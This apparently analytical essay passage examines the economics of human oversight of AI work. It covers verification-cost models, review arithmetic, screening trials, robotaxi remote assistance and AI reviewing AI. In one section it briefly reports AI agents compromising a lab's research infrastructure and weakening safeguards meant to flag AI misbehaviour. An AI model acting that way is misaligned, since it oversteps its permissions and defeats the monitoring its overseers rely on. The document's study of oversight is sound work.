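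Not every office worker could do care work, or would want to. In Japan, 14 per cent of people who left care work gave back pain as a reason. Robots that lift patients would remove one barrier and let older or weaker people apply. They would benefit patients and protect carers' backs, but they would also increase the number of people who can compete for the work.

It is less clear how much more care people would buy if AI made them much richer. Celebi and colleagues found that growth in national income explained long-term care spending only weakly. In their outlier-resistant estimates, growth in the share of people over 80 predicted it more reliably. This suggests that families buy long-term care because of need rather than income. But the study compared growth from year to year, so it could miss slower effects. A family whose income has doubled may take a decade to decide that an old parent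 should have more care.

Demand for carers has plenty of room to grow. Japanese nursing homes for permanent residents have about 1.2 residents for each care worker or nurse on the payroll. A resident who had a carer to himself for 16 waking hours a day would need 112 hours of care a week, or nearly three full-time carers, which is more than three times the present number per resident. If rich families began paying for such care privately, public homes would have to match the pay or lose staff. Carers would benefit, but people who depended on public care would benefit only if its budget kept up.

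### Whether a shortage of care limits the rest of the economy

Carers in a single care home meet both criteria of the bottleneck test. With half as many carers, the home could wash and dress only roughly half as many residents, and no machine can yet do that work well enough. In the economy as a whole, a shortage of carers has its effect mostly by changing how many hours other people work.

Suppose that 4 of an economy's 100 workers run a nursery, each looking after five children, and that each child has a parent who could not work without it. If two of the nursery staff leave, up to ten parents have to stay at home as well, so the economy loses up to 12 workers, six times as many as left the nursery. Some parents would get help from a grandmother or share the childcare, so the real loss would be smaller. Even the largest loss would be far less than half of total output, so childcare fails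 the first question for the economy as a whole. But a shortage could cost far more than the missing staff's wages, which is a good economic reason to subsidise childcare while parents' work is valuable.

The same reasoning applies to people who leave work to look after a parent, and it explains why the economic case weakens as AI improves. If software can do a working parent's job for a few pounds a day, output hardly falls when that parent stays at home. Care would then be supplementary in Restrepo's sense, because the rest of the economy could keep growing without more of it. A shortage would still harm children, old people and relatives who would rather be at work, but it would no longer cost employers much.

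Employers who need parents at work have a reason to support public spending on care, and they would lose that reason if they no longer needed those parents. Carers' pay would then depend more on what families could afford and what voters were willing to fund.

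## What it costs to have people check AI work

A company that has someone check an AI system's work mostly wants work it can safely use, whereas a family that hires a carer wants the carer's time and attention. The cost of establishing that work is correct and does what the client intended is called the verification cost, and most of it is people's time. Checking should therefore become more expensive relative to machine output, just as lessons did relative to shirts. But companies have more options than parents do, because they can check faster, check a sample or stop checking.

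### A thirty-minute review

Suppose an AI system writes tax opinions, and an expert who costs $100 an hour spends 30 minutes reviewing each one.

| AI's cost per opinion | Cost of the review | Total cost | Review's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $50 | $150 | 33% |
| $10 | $50 | $60 | 83% |
| $1 | $50 | $51 | 98% |

The first tenfold fall in the AI's cost saves $90 on each opinion, the second saves $9, and making the AI free would save only $1 more. After the second fall, the cost of an opinion depends almost entirely on the expert's pay, as the cost of a television programme came to depend on the performers' pay. If the expert's pay then doubles, the cost of an opinion rises from $51 to $101.

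Checking an opinion costs $50 in every row, while the total cost of a finished opinion falls to about a third of what it was. The company's spending on checking rises only if it checks more opinions or pays its experts more. An expert who reviews for eight hours a day can check 16 opinions, so a company that sells 1,600 a day needs 100 experts. If the lower price brings in ten times as many orders, it needs 1,000 experts, while its AI bill is a tenth of what it was at the start. As with the music teachers, whether those experts earn more depends on how many other people can do the work, in this case displaced accountants.

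The example treats the half-hour as fixed, so no amount of extra AI output makes up for a missing review. The elasticity of substitution between AI output and review is therefore zero, the most extreme case of a bottleneck. How close real companies are to this case depends on which work they can afford to check and what happens when work goes unchecked.

### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

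Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built a model of the whole economy around this problem. They give every task two costs:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / (compute × knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback time / experience

A task is difficult in this sense if doing it well depends on many things that are expensive to measure. Knowledge includes public information and what a company has recorded in its own data. The cost to automate falls quickly because companies keep adding compute and data.

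Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether the work was right. A programmer learns in milliseconds that a program won't compile, while an investor may wait years to learn that a start-up was a bad bet. Experience lowers the cost to verify because an expert can often foresee how something will turn out. That cost falls slowly, if at all, since people take years to gain experience and can't copy it to one another. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press summary, describes checking time as "fixed by biology", but in the model it isn't entirely fixed. Companies can shorten feedback time by keeping better records of what an AI system did, and they can train people on simulated cases.

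In the model, a company hands a task to AI when the cost to automate is below the wage it would otherwise pay. It has a person check the result when the cost to verify is below the most it will pay for safety on that task. These two comparisons divide work into four regimes. The examples in the table are only illustrations.

| | People can affordably check the result | Checking costs more than the budget |
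|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | Safe industrial zone (code that fails its tests within minutes if it is wrong) | Runaway risk zone (a corporate strategy whose faults appear years later) |
| A person is cheaper than AI | Human artisan zone (a plumbing repair) | Pure tacit zone (choosing which young scientists to back) |

The verifiable share is the proportion of all tasks in the safe industrial zone. Suppose people can afford to check half of all tasks, and that these tasks are no easier or harder to automate than the rest.

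| Tasks that AI does more cheaply | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 60% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Once AI can do everything, more compute no longer raises the share of its work that people can afford to check. Only cheaper checking or bigger budgets can raise it. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to use AI even in the "runaway risk zone", where its work is too expensive to check, because it saves them money and much of the harm falls on other people.

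### How far to trust the model

The formula for the cost to verify multiplies the expert's wage by the whole feedback time, but an investment adviser who waits five years for a result doesn't spend five years on the case. Catalini and colleagues justify the formula by arguing that the checker stays responsible until the outcome is known. That responsibility creates a liability cost, which depends more on the size of the possible loss than on the checker's hourly pay. The price of a radiologist's signature also covered both review time and liability. Merging the two can make work with slow feedback look impossible to check when a two-hour review would catch most of the mistakes.

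Catalini and colleagues' model also includes a "verification cost disease", in which more experienced checkers make checking more expensive. Suppose an expert with twice the experience checks a tax opinion in 15 minutes instead of 30, but charges $300 an hour instead of $100. Her review costs $75 instead of $50. Unlike the musicians in Baumol's example, she is paid more because the best experts are scarce. A company will hire the cheaper reviewer whenever that reviewer can find the same errors, so the effect should be limited to the hardest work.

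A more serious problem is that Catalini and colleagues' equations don't support their claim that human checking puts a ceiling on output. The equations combine human judgement with machine work at an elasticity of one, chosen to keep the mathematics simple. At that elasticity the two-task economy had no ceiling, and the human share of income stayed the same however much the machine produced. The verifiable share doesn't set a ceiling either, because it counts kinds of task and doesn't limit how many jobs of each kind people can check. Their discussion does say that checkers can't keep up with the volume and that companies will have to check samples, but the equations leave this out. The model is therefore useful for identifying where checking will be hard to afford, but it doesn't predict what share of spending will go to checking.

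They also haven't fitted the model to data. They take the expert's wage and the checking budget as given, so the model doesn't predict how many checkers companies will employ or what those checkers will earn. They point out that the first widely used AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. This fits the model, but those were also among the first things AI could do well.

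Testing the model would take records of many tasks, showing what the AI cost, how many minutes people spent reviewing its work, how long mistakes took to come to light and whether the company checked at all. If Catalini and colleagues are right, companies will stop human review soonest on tasks where mistakes surface late, even if the AI is no more reliable there than elsewhere, and companies facing stricter liability will keep it longer. Researchers could get part of the evidence by comparing American states that now require a person to review insurers' refusals with states that don't.

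### When a check pays

Catalini and colleagues leave the checking budget to be filled in from outside, but simple arithmetic gives a first estimate. A check pays for itself if

chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × harm avoided > cost of the check

Suppose 2 per cent of tax opinions contain a serious error, the 30-minute review finds half of these, and each error that gets through costs $10,000. Each $50 review then prevents an average of $100 of harm (0.02 × 0.5 × $10,000). If a better AI system lowers the error rate to 0.5 per cent, the same review prevents only $25 of harm and costs more than it saves. The break-even error rate is 1 per cent.

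As AI improves, people usually also use more of it. The next table assumes that as the error rate falls, the company goes from 1,000 opinions to 100,000.

| | 1,000 opinions, 2% wrong | 100,000 opinions, 0.5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions with errors | 20 | 500 |
| Harm if nobody checks | $200,000 | $5 million |
| Cost of checking all of them | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Harm prevented by checking all of them | $100,000 | $2.5 million |

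Each opinion is four times as safe as before, but total harm without checks is 25 times as high. If the company used to check every opinion and now checks none, the harm that gets through rises 50-fold, from $100,000 to $5 million.

A company that pays for all its own mistakes would still be right to stop checking, because it can cover the $50 of expected harm per tax opinion in its price. The total harm matters more when someone else bears it or when the errors arrive together. A human tax adviser's mistakes are fairly scattered, but an AI system that misreads a rule may repeat the mistake in every opinion that depends on it. A company that could absorb 500 unrelated claims over several years might not survive 500 in the same month.

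Reviews will probably get shorter before they disappear. Suppose each extra minute of review finds the same fraction of the remaining errors, and 30 minutes finds half of all errors. The chance of finding a given error in t minutes is then 1 − e^(−t/43). The company gains most by reviewing until another minute would cost as much as the harm it would prevent.

| Error rate | Most profitable length of review | Errors found |
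|---|---|---|
| 2% | 44 minutes | 64% |
| 1% | 14 minutes | 28% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% |

Below an error rate of about 0.7 per cent, reviewing an opinion costs more than it saves, however short the review. Just above that rate, the company has a record of a person approving every opinion, but that person had only a few minutes for each and missed most of the errors. Judging how much oversight a company has therefore requires knowing how long reviewers spend on each opinion, as well as whether they approved it.

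Error rates can also vary widely between jobs. Suppose the 0.5 per cent average comes from an error rate of 4 per cent on the tenth of opinions that cover unusual cases and about 0.1 per cent on the rest. Checking all 100,000 opinions loses money, but checking only the 10,000 unusual ones costs $500,000 and prevents $2 million of harm. This reduces the average cost of checking from $50 to $5 for each opinion sold. Oversight therefore gets much cheaper if a company can tell in advance which jobs are risky, and AI systems may do part of that sorting.

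The harm a check can prevent also depends on when the check happens. Someone who approves a payment before an AI system sends it can prevent the whole loss, while someone who reads the records the next morning may recover some of it or none. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish control over the data a system can see from control over what it does, which applies when the system acts. By the arithmetic above, a company should place its expensive human checks just before the steps it can't undo.

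### Errors that later work builds on

Tax opinions don't depend on each other, so one mistake harms one client. But in a long project each step relies on earlier ones, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

Suppose a company has AI build something in ten steps, each on top of the last, and a fault does $10,000 of harm in the step where it occurs and in each later step. The error rate is 0.5 per cent a step, and a $50 review finds half of the faults. If the steps were ten unrelated jobs, each review would prevent only $25 of harm on average, so none would be worthwhile. In the chain, reviewing the first step prevents $250 of harm on average, because a fault there damages all ten steps. Reviewing the eighth prevents $75, the ninth breaks even at $50, and the last prevents $25. The company should therefore review eight of the ten steps, at the same error rate. This slightly overstates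 the number, because a review of the fifth step may also catch a fault inherited from the second.

The value of early reviews depends on how long the company has to correct a fault. If it can test the finished product before release and rerun all ten steps for a few dollars, one good review at the end is enough. Early reviews are worth more when a rerun is expensive or when faults reach other people before the final review, for example in a data set that other teams are already using.

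Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, studied how to schedule a limited number of reviews in one long job. In their model, an AI system builds something in stages without knowing exactly what the person wants. Each review brings the work back towards what the person wants, and the work then drifts further away with each stage until the next review. Long gaps between reviews lead to more total error because the drift accumulates. If the error grows by one unit a stage, six stages without a review add up to 21 units (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6), while two stretches of three stages with a review between them add up to 12.

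If every review took the same time, even spacing would be best. But later reviews take longer because there is more to read, so the best schedule puts more of them near the start and leaves wider gaps later. Luo and Ding found support for this in experiments where AI systems wrote literature reviews and built web pages. Their model assumes that drift depends only on the number of stages since the last review, so it leaves out mistakes inherited from earlier stages. Where later stages build on earlier mistakes, the case for checking early should be stronger than their model implies.

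### How people check AI work now

Few researchers have timed people checking AI work in their ordinary jobs. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) write in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks. They interviewed 17 software developers who supervise AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and nearly all 17 used agents several times a week.

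These developers set limits on what an agent could do before giving it a task, worked out a plan with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. A cost estimate that includes only the final review, like the 30 minutes in the tax example, will therefore be too low. But time spent on planning may shorten the review.

The developers found agents' code hard to review, and many of their habits were ways to avoid reading all of it. Some treated passing the automated tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is risky, since Dhanorkar and colleagues cite other studies that found agents' code that passed its tests but didn't work. They conclude that developers choose "efficient, not perfect, oversight", as one would expect given the time that checking takes. The developers were experienced and worked at well-resourced companies, so less experienced users will probably find checking harder.

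Other research shows that the volume of work to check is rising. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite a study in which organisations that used the coding agent in Cursor, a popular programming tool, merged 26 per cent more changes into their shared code than organisations that didn't. Reviewers would have needed 26 per cent more hours to spend as long on each change, or about a fifth less time per change to keep their hours the same. Comparisons of agents with older coding assistants suggest that people shift towards monitoring and debugging when agents write the code.

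OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its researchers had to intervene at least once in over half of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that its agents completed successfully. It published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, in November. OpenAI's agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, double the 23 per cent of March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so part of the rise may not come from better AI.

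Estimating human time per task shows what such rates mean for the cost of oversight. Suppose a task would take a person three hours, and someone spends 30 minutes checking the agent's attempt, then does the task from scratch if the agent has failed.

| Tasks the agent finishes unaided | Human time per task | Checking's share of human time |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (March) | 2 hours 49 minutes | 18% |
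| 46% (October) | 2 hours 7 minutes | 24% |
| 90% | 48 minutes | 63% |
| 100% | 30 minutes | 100% |

At present, people would spend most of their time fixing failures, and checking would save more time as the agents improved. Checking becomes most of the human work only when failures are rare, and by then the company may wonder whether it still needs the check. A failure takes the most human time when someone has to redo the task from scratch, and much less when the agent's work needs only a short correction.

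Human checking doesn't seem to have capped output at the companies that use AI most. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a November report by METR on AI research at Anthropic (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This is evidence against a hard limit so far, but weaker evidence about oversight itself, because a company can keep up its pace for some time by checking less, and a measure of capabilities doesn't count unnoticed errors.

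### When compute costs more than the person

In the tax example, AI's cost fell to a dollar while the expert still cost $50. At OpenAI, by contrast, researchers' use of AI is expensive. EconoTimes reports that in October the median researcher there used $2,400 of AI a day, and one at the 90th percentile used $23,000, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. The next table shows the largest share of the total cost that human checking could make up if a researcher did nothing else for eight hours a day. The hourly costs are illustrative.

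| Cost of the researcher per hour | With $2,400 of AI a day | With $23,000 of AI a day |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 25% | 3% |
| $500 | 63% | 15% |

OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own models, so the table understates the human share there. It is a better guide for outside companies that pay list price, but few of them could spend as much. Mink's *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* describes large budgets for running AI as one of the advantages that leading AI companies have over others.

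The median researcher's AI use roughly quadrupled in about two months, from a little over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400. Emberson found the same pace in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. This growth can't last, since another year of monthly doubling would bring the figure to nearly $10 million a day. EconoTimes lists several possible causes of the increase, including more activity and a switch to more expensive models.

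Both examples fit the weak-links account, in which machines' share of the cost shrinks unless they keep taking on new tasks. The AI that writes tax opinions takes on no new tasks, while OpenAI's researchers have been giving agents longer and more complex work and running several at once. By mid-August, the research organisation's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked.

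The researchers evidently think the agents are worth the money. The median researcher said they would give up 30 per cent of the team's compute or 40 per cent of its staff to keep the agents, though the question was hypothetical.

Expensive compute gives companies another reason to keep people involved. Suppose an agent is about to spend $500 on a long task, and there is a 20 per cent chance that it has misunderstood the instructions. A person who spends 15 minutes reading its plan, at a cost of $25, and notices half of such misunderstandings saves $50 of compute on average. The check saves money even if a mistake would harm nobody. Luo and Ding began their work after noticing that human oversight of long jobs often reduced both rework and the amount of computing used. If the same task later costs $5, the check will cost more than it saves. Falling compute prices therefore weaken this argument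 for oversight while making oversight a larger share of the bill.

Some mistakes do far more harm than wasting compute. In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened its controls, and used much of the computing for those models to test the new safeguards. In October, according to EconoTimes, it reported that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. The rule for when a check is worthwhile requires an estimate of the harm it could prevent, and nobody could have reliably estimated the harm from either incident in advance.

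EconoTimes reports that the time OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) rose 77 per cent between January and September. This was the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracked. OpenAI attributed it to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of the July incident, so part of its oversight spending was a response to harm that had already happened.

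## How far machines can take over the checking

Checking gets steadily more expensive relative to AI output only if it keeps taking the same amount of human time. In the tax example, software that halved the 30-minute review would save the company $25 an opinion once, and after that the cost would follow the expert's pay. Oversight would be a progressive activity in Baumol's sense only if the human time for each piece of work kept falling year after year, as the labour needed to build a car did. That can happen where people look only at exceptions. Where someone has to look at every piece, the human time can't fall below the time it takes to look at one.

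### Reviewing only the risky cases

The best evidence comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, which were 7.2 per cent of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more, and radiologists were told to look at the marks only after reading the scan themselves.

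*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44 per cent fewer than the 109,692 in the standard group. They also found more cancers in the AI group, 338 against 262, with almost the same number of false alarms, 772 against 765.

A screening method can find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones, so the main measure in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be chance, but the result ruled out the 20 per cent increase that the researchers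 had set as their limit. Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it.

The 44 per cent is a reduction in the number of readings. Radiologists probably saved a smaller share of their time, because most of the readings that disappeared were second looks at low-risk scans, which are quick. The Swedish method can never save much more than half of the readings, however good the software becomes, because one radiologist still reads every scan.

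A Spanish trial removed that floor by letting software clear low-risk scans on its own, while two radiologists read the others with AI support. Researchers had the scans of 31,301 women read both this way and the standard way. According to *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography* (2026), the radiologists' workload fell by 64 per cent and cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But doctors called back 15 per cent more women for further tests, which exceeded the trial's limit, and those tests also take staff time. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI reading alone found about 98 per cent as many cancers as two radiologists, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. By that measure, human readings could fall to zero, and any remaining radiologist would be there for legal reasons or to take responsibility.

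Researchers can test a mammogram score against thousands of confirmed cancers, but a company that uses an AI agent for office work often has little more to go on than the agent's stated confidence. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much human review stated confidence can save. They gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Their rule accepted an answer if the stated confidence was above a threshold and otherwise sent it to a clinician. They chose the threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

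Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8 per cent of the cases used to choose the threshold, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5 per cent. To qualify as at least 76 per cent reliable, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2 per cent of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6 per cent. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong than GPT-5.4's was. Chatrath and colleagues' figures imply that about 84 per cent of Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were right, compared with about 78 per cent of GPT-5.4's.

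The gap between those two systems partly depends on which thresholds were available. Some systems give only a few different confidence figures, so a small change in the threshold can send many more cases to review. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the same accuracy as MiniMax-M3 and a more informative confidence signal, yet 61.9 per cent of its cases needed review, compared with 33.9 per cent for MiniMax-M3. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A company that switches to a more accurate model therefore can't assume the new model will be better at flagging its remaining mistakes.

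The cost of human review also rose quickly with the reliability target. At a target of 85 per cent, every system needed people to review more than 90 per cent of its cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians get 90 per cent of reviewed cases right, so no amount of review could push reliability above 90 per cent. Better agents would need less review at each target, but a company that wants to be much more reliable than its agent will still pay people to review most of the work.

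### One person for many vehicles

Remote assistants for driverless taxis advise only the cars that ask for help. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's robotaxi company, disclosed that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 cars. The company told a US senator that its assistants had never driven cars remotely on American roads, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some assistants could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour, but had done so only in training.

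Waymo's cars drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week, or about ten miles a ride. Keeping seventy remote assistants on duty at any time takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 1.8 minutes a ride. A taxi driver averaging 20 miles an hour would spend about half an hour on a ten-mile ride. Remote assistance therefore takes about 6 per cent as much human time as driving, and at $30 an hour it would cost about 90 cents a ride.

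The company also employs people whose hours these figures leave out. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) describes research suggesting that robotaxi services move work to other roles when they remove the driver.

The ratio could keep rising as the cars need less help, which would make this kind of oversight progressive. Its limit depends on how often cars need help and whether they need it at the same time. Seventy people can give 3,000 cars at most 1.4 minutes of attention each per hour. That may be enough on an ordinary day, but during a flood or a power cut, dozens of cars in one city could need help at once. To respond quickly, a company has to pay for assistants who are idle most of the time.

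Outsiders can't tell how close current staffing is to that limit. Senator Ed Markey asked seven operators in February 2026 how often people step in, according to his office, but the companies would not say (Hawkins, 2026, *Robotaxi companies won’t say how often remote operators intervene*).

Regulators can prevent the saving in labour by fixing the ratio of operators to vehicles. China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, partly because of worries about taxi drivers' jobs, but has since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. Under that rule, Waymo would need 1,000 people on duty and about 25 minutes of human time per ride, nearly as much as with a driver. The rule would make the job stagnant, as the two-pilot requirement does in flying.

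### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a computer can check a whole proof if it is written in a formal language such as Lean. A small program checks that each step follows logically from the steps before it. By late 2026, AI systems were producing new research mathematics with proofs in this form. An expert might need weeks to check a long proof by hand, while a computer may need minutes. Making the proof ten times as long adds little to the cost of checking it by computer.

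People still have to confirm that the statement proved is the one they wanted. A computer would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is divisible by 7, but the claim is true only because no such primes exist, so nobody would learn anything from it. A long formal statement can have the same fault, but harder to notice, if its conditions can never all hold together. Definitions can also mislead. In Lean, 3 minus 5 is 0 if both are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), so a statement that involves subtraction may be true in Lean and false in ordinary arithmetic.

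A mathematician therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, which may fill a page even when the proof fills thousands of lines. The time this takes depends on how long and complicated the statement and definitions are, and no longer on how hard the theorem is to prove.

The method extends to software where people can say exactly what they want. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses machine-checked proofs to decide whether it is safe to restore an AI agent to an earlier state. The answer is reliable only if the record of what the agent did is complete and the rules it should follow are written down correctly. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary software tests, which cover only the properties somebody thought to specify, so a program that passes may fail a stricter test.

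Nobody can yet write a formal definition of a sound tax opinion, because soundness depends on how a court would read the law. AI can draft formal definitions, but a person has to check them. Formal proof can guarantee the arithmetic and logic in work like this, but an expert still has to judge whether the right rules were applied.

### When AI reviews AI

An AI review that costs a few cents is easily worth paying for, even if errors are rare. Suppose an AI reviewer reads the 100,000 tax opinions from the earlier example, of which 500 contain serious errors, and catches four in five of them. The error rate falls from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent. A $50 human review that finds half of the remaining errors would then prevent only $5 of harm on average, down from $25.

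A second AI reviewer that also catches four in five errors should reduce the remaining 100 to 20. It will do so only if it is just as good at the errors that the first reviewer missed. If it misses 80 of those 100, the company has paid for two reviews and still has 80 faulty opinions. In general,

chance that both miss an error = chance that the first misses it × chance that the second misses it, given that the first did

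Wang and colleagues recommend measuring the last term directly, because a reviewer's overall accuracy doesn't reveal it.

*EviSearch*, a system that copies data from clinical trial reports into tables, shows how much AI agents' mistakes can overlap. Two agents each filled in the table and got about 90 and 92 per cent of its cells right. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on only about 0.8 per cent of cells. Instead, nearly 5 per cent of cells were wrong and not flagged by disagreement between the agents, about six times as many. *EviSearch* (2026) reports that people who reviewed the flagged cells found only 40 per cent of the errors.

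| What people reviewed | Share of cells reviewed | Accuracy of the table afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 91.7% |
| Cells chosen at random | 15.6% | 93.0% |
| Cells flagged by disagreement | 15.6% | 95.2% |
| Flagged cells and cells that both agents left empty | 63.4% | 98.0% |

Reviewing the cells where the agents disagreed still removed more than twice as many errors as reviewing the same number of cells at random. More than half of the errors it missed were in cells that both agents had left empty because they had failed to find something in the report. A human who checks only what the agents wrote would miss these errors too. Some of the shared errors may also come from the reports, because a confusing sentence can mislead two quite different readers.

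Two AI reviewers that agree may therefore both be wrong, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show that they are right. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents doing office work, judge models from two companies gave the same verdict on 96.6 per cent of checks. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated review of research, an Anthropic model agreed with OpenAI models on 90 per cent of a sample of decisions about which papers to consider. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence when the systems share blind spots. Using another company's model reduces this risk only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

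The evidence an AI judge reads matters as much as the model it runs on. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72 per cent of them, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. They conclude that an AI judge adds most when it reads evidence that the system it is judging didn't use. They used an AI model to analyse the failures, so their percentages may contain errors that a human would have noticed.

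Independent evidence can also leave people with less to check by reducing false alarms. Wang and colleagues cite a study of AI monitors that approve payments. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources of evidence blocked 0.9 per cent of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4 per cent. For every 100,000 correct payments, people would have to sort out 900 instead of 7,400.

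It can be hard to tell whether an AI reviewer is worse than a human one, because human reviewers are inconsistent too. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), six clinicians rated the urgency of readings from patients at home. When they rated some of the same cases again, they gave the same answer 76 per cent of the time. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 60 per cent of cases, and an AI agent agreed with a clinician on 62 per cent. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer agreed with the majority of three human experts on 28 of 40 statistical analyses, but the experts often disagreed with one another.

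For work like this, a human check is one more imperfect opinion. It is worth paying for if people catch errors that all the AI reviewers miss. A company can find that out only by having people review a sample of the work that every AI reviewer approved.

### What happens to the reviewers' attention

Someone who reviews 16 tax opinions a day at an error rate of 0.5 per cent will encounter a serious error about once every 12 working days. If an AI reviewer has already reduced the rate to 0.1 per cent, that falls to about once every three months. Few people can read the thousandth opinion as suspiciously as the first, so the assumption in earlier calculations that a 30-minute review finds half of the errors at any error rate is probably too generous when errors are very rare.

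Frequent requests cause a similar problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve because an agent keeps asking them for permission. The paper connects this with the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a machine does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in. It is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large the problem is.

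Better tools may save time without catching more errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, had people check answers that an AI agent had found on the web. In their final study, 12 people used both an existing display of the agent's steps and a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster with the new display, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier round, people who wrongly accepted an answer often said they did so because the agent's approach was reasonable.

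By letting reviewers find the same errors in less time, the new display would reduce the cost of each review. The extra confidence does harm later, when someone relies on a wrong answer without checking it again. Twelve people are too few to show how large either effect is. Wang and colleagues cite a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, in which participants were also confident while missing defects. They had run general checks when they needed tests aimed at the particular fault.

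In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists could see each scan's risk score. Hernström and colleagues intended the score to shape their expectations, making them more alert to cancer in high-risk scans and less likely to raise false alarms in low-risk ones. The benefit depends on the score being right, because radiologists are likely to look less closely at a low-scoring scan even if it shows a cancer.

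Measuring reviewers' attention also costs money. A company can add opinions that contain known errors to the reviewers' work and count how many of those errors they catch. If one in every 20 opinions is a test, the company pays for about 5 per cent more reviews and learns whether the others are worth paying for. Without such a test, it cannot tell a reviewer who finds no errors because there are none from one who has stopped reading.

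### Deciding what is wanted and answering for the result

Inspection is the part of oversight where machines can save a lot of human time. As software improves, people spend less time sorting cases by risk, checking proofs and making first reviews, and the remaining hours depend increasingly on the exceptions. The savings are largest where software can measure success, as in screening and mathematics, and smallest where experts disagree about what a good answer is.

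Deciding what is wanted doesn't speed up in the same way. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's idea of a correct answer often changed while the agent was working, and one participant noticed an error and decided it was acceptable. They expect people to keep reviewing results even as models improve, because people may not know exactly what they want until they see an attempt. AI can ask good questions and offer examples, but people still have to spend time choosing.

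The cost of deciding what is wanted depends on how many pieces of work the decision covers. A tax firm can decide once how cautious its opinions should be and apply the answer 100,000 times. If two partners spend a week on that decision at $300 an hour each, they add about 24 cents to the cost of each opinion. Someone who commissions a single report or building pays the whole cost of deciding. For one-off work, deciding what is wanted is likely to become the larger part of the bill, and that part will rise and fall with the pay of whoever decides.

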